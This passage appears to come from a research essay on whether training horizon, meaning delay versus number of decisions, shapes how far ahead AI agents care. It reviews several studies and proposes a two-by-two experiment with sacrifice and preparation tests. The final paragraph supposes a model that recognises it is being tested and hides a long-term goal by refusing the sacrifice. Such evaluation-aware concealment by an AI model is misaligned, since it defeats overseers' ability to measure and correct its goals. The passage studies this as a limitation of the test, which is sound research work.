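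The prompt asked which offer the user should take, so these figures describe the model's advice. An agent could recommend long-term investments to a customer and still send whichever email gets the quickest replies. Questions about money are weak evidence of how far ahead a model cares, though they would be easy to run before and after training.

Other experiments vary task length, but they measure it in steps or tokens. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained at horizons labelled from 4K to 16K. The 4K agent tended to give up too early, and the 16K agent tended to continue too long. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13.0 rounds on average, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and took 23.1. On another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script,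 noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. These results show that training length can affect how long an agent persists, which is different from how much it cares about later results.

A training limit can also carry over into later behaviour. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) argues that a model rewarded only for answers that finish within a set length learns to stop near that length even when it has more room. But in *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on 50-step bandit problems still did about as well as standard algorithms over 300 steps, although the paper calls this generalization fragile.

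### An experiment that separates delay from chain length

None of these studies varies delay and chain length separately. A two-by-two experiment could, using copies of one open model and a simulated sales business. Every run would have 20 coupled decisions in its first ten hours. The result would arrive either one day or 90 days after the last decision, by the simulation's calendar. The model would make all 20 decisions in half of the runs and only the first in the other half, where a frozen copy of an already trained agent would make the remaining 19.

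Placing all the decisions at the start keeps the delay nearly the same for each. The sums of money, the chances of success and the quality of the early signs should also be the same in all four groups, and the early signs should disagree with the result in, say, 20% of cases. Since a single decision gives a clearer training signal than several do, the researchers should train each group until it reaches the same score rather than for the same number of updates.

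The tests would use unfamiliar tasks, such as managing a garden or maintaining a bridge, without any further training:

- **Distance in days:** the model chooses between plans whose benefits arrive after a day, a month, a year or ten years.
- **Distance in steps:** all the benefits arrive on the same day, but after 5, 20 or 100 further decisions.
- **Preparation:** the model can save money or write notes, sometimes with decisions still to come and sometimes with none.
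- **Sacrifice:** the model can give up some of the result that counts towards its score in return for a larger benefit after scoring ends.

The views in this section predict different results:

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training gives no pressure beyond its own span | The 90-day groups give more weight than the one-day groups to results within 90 days. No group makes the sacrifice. |
| Longer episodes encourage longer goals | The 90-day groups also give more weight to results after day 90, and they make the sacrifice more often. |
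| Models measure time in steps | The groups that made 20 decisions look more steps ahead, and the dates make little difference. |
| Long-term goals come from imitation | All four groups look about as far ahead as the original model. |
| Goals have no time limit by default | All four groups look further ahead than training required, by similar amounts. |

A separate prediction from the argument about budgets and notes is that the groups that made 20 decisions should prepare more when decisions remain, whether their results came after one day or 90.

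Two extra groups would be useful. The first would receive an immediate score based on a prediction of the 90-day result. If Carlsmith's converse case is right, this group should look at least as far ahead as the groups that received the real result. The second would spread its 20 decisions over the 90 days, as a real business would, to test whether acting throughout the period has an effect beyond the separate effects of delay and chain length.

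Each group would need several training runs, because two models with the same training score can generalize differently. Asking one model more test questions wouldn't replace those runs. Even with more runs, the sacrifice test could miss a long-term goal, because a model that understood it was being tested might refuse the sacrifice to protect that goal. Small models are less likely to do this, but they are also less able to predict events 90 days away, so finding no effect in a small model would be weak evidence about a more capable one.
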